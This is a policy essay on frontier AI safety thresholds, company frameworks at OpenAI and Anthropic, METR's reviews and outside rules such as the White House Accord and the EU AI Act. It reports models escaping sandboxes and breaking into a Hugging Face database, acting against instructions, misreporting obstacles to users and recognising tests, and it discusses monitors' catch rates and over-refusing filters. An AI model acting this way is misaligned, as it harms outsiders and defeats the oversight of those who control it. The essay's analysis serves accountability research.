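In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It then released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore triggered extra protection without setting a level of risk above which OpenAI would refuse to release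 the model.

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back an update at a commercial cost. But one of GPT-6.1's two shortcomings was how it reported its work to users, and in two tests GPT-6.2 Astra then left obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 at reporting its work. Without a published limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard applied to GPT-6.1 or whether the company changed that standard.

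According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the account OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, the company has introduced "safety cases", which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include release test results, but it can also rest on experts' opinions about why a failure is unlikely.

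According to the same account, a research model in training used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access from a network that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false.

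An auditor could check these numerical limits, but they concern how quickly a company responds to a problem. A company could meet all of them and still have a model that often exceeds its permissions. The limits also help only when monitoring detects the problem.

Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which includes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, governs safety practices across the company, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The committee has had the authority to delay a release since 2024, but the level of risk at which it would have to do so isn't known.

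Internal use needs its own floor because a model can harm outsiders before it is released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two OpenAI models that left a test environment in July and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back another unreleased model, which had published benchmark results against instructions. Testing only before public release would have come too late in both cases.

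### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier framework with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. The policy gives a veto over large advances in capability to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some board members. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review it.

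Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from "very low" in February. The argument for this rating has eight claims. One is that undiscovered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

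Two readers can accept the same claims about risk and still reach very different estimates when the probabilities are given in words. One might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and put the chance that mitigation fails at 20%, which gives a 0.2% chance of misalignment that nothing would stop. Another might put them at 10% and 50%, which gives a 5% chance.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of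 the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For later models, the doubt about the methods matters more than the agreement about July's models. If a method would probably give the answer "low risk" for both a safe model and a dangerous one, that answer is hardly evidence of safety. And if risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, that reason weakens with every more capable version.

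The review was limited because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Much of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't do that research.

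In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used much more internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

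A threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases because estimates can be this uncertain. Suppose the limit were a doubling of the rate, which falls within the estimated range. A release test compares the high, pessimistic end of the range with the limit, so the company would have to treat the threshold as crossed until it had better data. If the company acted only when a crossing was certain, the same estimate would let it continue.

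Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic promised its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

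Because the reports come out several months apart, updates between them also have to appear in other documents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the August report's July coverage date, so the report no longer described the company's newest models by the time METR's review appeared in October. Reports would go out of date sooner if capabilities advanced faster.

A framework also can't help where nobody applies the safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations for 11 months. Most coverage of the report concentrated on the misalignment rating. The gap shows that a filter's measured error rate is only part of its failure rate. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and 2% of harmful requests never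 reach it, then

0.98 × 1% + 2% = 2.98%

of them get past, nearly three times the rate measured in a test of the filter. The share of conversations that a filter covers is easy to count from a company's own logs, so it would be a good place for a numerical floor.

### Rules from outside the companies

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee.

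The first deadlines are close. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the companies agreed to in early December:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls;
- by the same January date, aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

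The Accord specifies no failure rate, and its minimum standards apply to each company's internal controls. The auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a company intended its monitor to catch 80% of unauthorized actions and it did, the monitor would pass the audit while missing one in five. Such an audit could still have found Anthropic's missing filters, because they were not operating at all.

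Enforcement is weak. President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and spoke of companies policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* adds that nothing published in early October gave the new federal task force a role in enforcing the pledge. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said that the government won't just wait for companies to report on themselves. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. In June, the president had ordered a separate voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility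 Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The EU AI Act comes closer to setting numerical limits. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. They must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions for use, and reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. The Act requires a threshold but generally leaves its value to the provider. It also lets providers agree some later changes in advance, at the first assessment, much as change control plans do for medical devices.

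These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, with a voluntary code of practice. The code, as quoted in METR's comparison, requires signatories to define "measurable" tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must describe capabilities, though a company may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. A company can therefore satisfy this requirement by defining tiers based on what its model can do, without setting a limit on how often the model does harm.

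California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it does not set the level of safety the company must promise.

Proposals in Congress include the Frontier Act and a variation on it drafted by Anthropic, which Politico published in October. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who thinks this sets an enormously high bar. Mowshowitz himself objects to how much state law the draft would override. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the wording on state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that in June, when few others did, he publicly called for the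 government to have the power to block releases.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December | Each company |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Each company, which must then comply |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Each company, in measurable tiers |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly the provider, in advance |
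| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | A court, case by case, for blocking a model |

None of the five contains a maximum failure rate for frontier models.

### Incentives to move the threshold

A company that sets δ after seeing its test results can always pass. If the upper confidence bound is 3%, it can declare 3.1% acceptable. It can also change the test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results depend on small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. A company can also publish only the tests that went well.

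Both leading American developers changed their thresholds, or began to rewrite them, as their models got close to reaching them. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds.

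This doesn't prove bad faith. People who wrote thresholds in 2023 had to describe systems that nobody had seen, and a badly worded threshold ought to be corrected. But outsiders can't tell a correction from a convenient change if either happens just as a model reaches the threshold. A company could show the difference by reporting each new model's results against both the old and new thresholds, just as it should compare updates with more than the latest version.

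The law can discourage developers from making precise commitments. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, so one that promises at most one failure in 10,000 could be found in breach simply by counting failures. It is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Publishing a number also gives critics something to measure, and exposes the company to embarrassment that a competitor without a published number avoids.

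Competition adds to the pressure. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better cybersecurity safeguards, and that it probably lost a significant part of its lead by waiting. He also says that Anthropic's strict biology filters block enough legitimate research that rivals advertise their models as more permissive. Amodei has an interest in making these claims, but the mechanism is plausible, since customers notice a refused request at once and rarely see the harm that a filter prevented.

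One company's floor also doesn't bind customers who can go elsewhere. Suppose that the company in the running example keeps Y, which gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in category D, and turns down a more useful candidate that breaks the floor. If a share s of its users in D move to a rival with a rate of 8%, the rate across all of the original users is

(1 − s) × 0.5% + s × 8%.

This exceeds 1% once s is greater than 1 in 15. The company would still meet its own floor, but its former and current customers together would receive more harmful answers than the floor allows.

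A common standard would reduce this problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a minimum standard for safeguards that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built from protections developers already use. OpenAI has said in a policy statement that it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and argue for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

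Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that anyone could write good standards yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should produce and publish much more evidence before auditors try to verify those claims. Competitors could then copy practices that work, independent scientists could weigh safety against speed without a company's financial stake, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The last benefit is directly relevant to the Accord, because it has each company hire its own auditor.

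### Fixed limits or judgement

A fixed numerical floor is most useful when a company is under pressure to lower it. If the company commits to the failure rate, the test and the error probability before it trains a model, it can't lower its standard as the launch date approaches. Outsiders can check the result without relying on anyone's opinion, and they can compare two companies that use the same floor. If OpenAI had published its limit for accurate reporting to users, the dispute over whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 missed could be settled by comparing two numbers.

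The best reply is that the worst harms are the hardest to count. Verifying a floor of one failure in a million would take millions of test cases, drawn from future situations that nobody can list. A model that recognizes it is being tested could pass every one of them. A numerical floor can also reward the wrong behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's guidance on evaluations, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals as safe, while failing people who need help.

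This reply is convincing for a direct limit on catastrophes but much less convincing for the safeguards against them. A company can plant unauthorized actions in its own systems and count how many its monitor catches. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent cases, the company can be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of actions of that kind. The result would not cover an action that a model disguised in a new way, but it would give a board or an auditor more information than a statement that monitoring is robust.

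The argument for judgement is that people can respond to things no test anticipated. Expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o when every number looked good. METR's reviewers reached a sensible view of Claude Opus 4.6 by considering evidence Anthropic's report had left out. Amodei similarly defends the changes to Anthropic's policy as flexibility the company needs. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes an essay by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest. Robinson attributes the problem more to culture than to specific rules. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way.

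But the people who exercise this judgement usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and they can relax a flexible standard as easily as tighten it. OpenAI's leaders heard the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and launched it anyway. Outsiders can't correct such a decision when they see only the conclusion, or when the company has redacted the most important evidence. Robinson's resignation is also a reason not to rely on culture alone.

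The two approaches can work together if judgement can only add to a floor. Suppose that a candidate must pass a release test with an error probability of 5% and also satisfy a panel of experts. An unsafe candidate then has at most a 5% chance of release, however poor the panel is, because the panel can reject candidates but can't rescue them. If executives may instead override failed tests, and they do so one time in five regardless of the reason for the failure, the chance rises to as much as

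5% + 95% × 20% = 24%.

The one good reason to override a floor is that an update that misses it can still reduce harm if the version in use is even less safe. A company could commit in advance to permitting such an update only when a test shows that it is safer than the current version in every category that misses its floor, and worse by no more than an agreed margin in the others. The company would also have to report that the floor is still not met.
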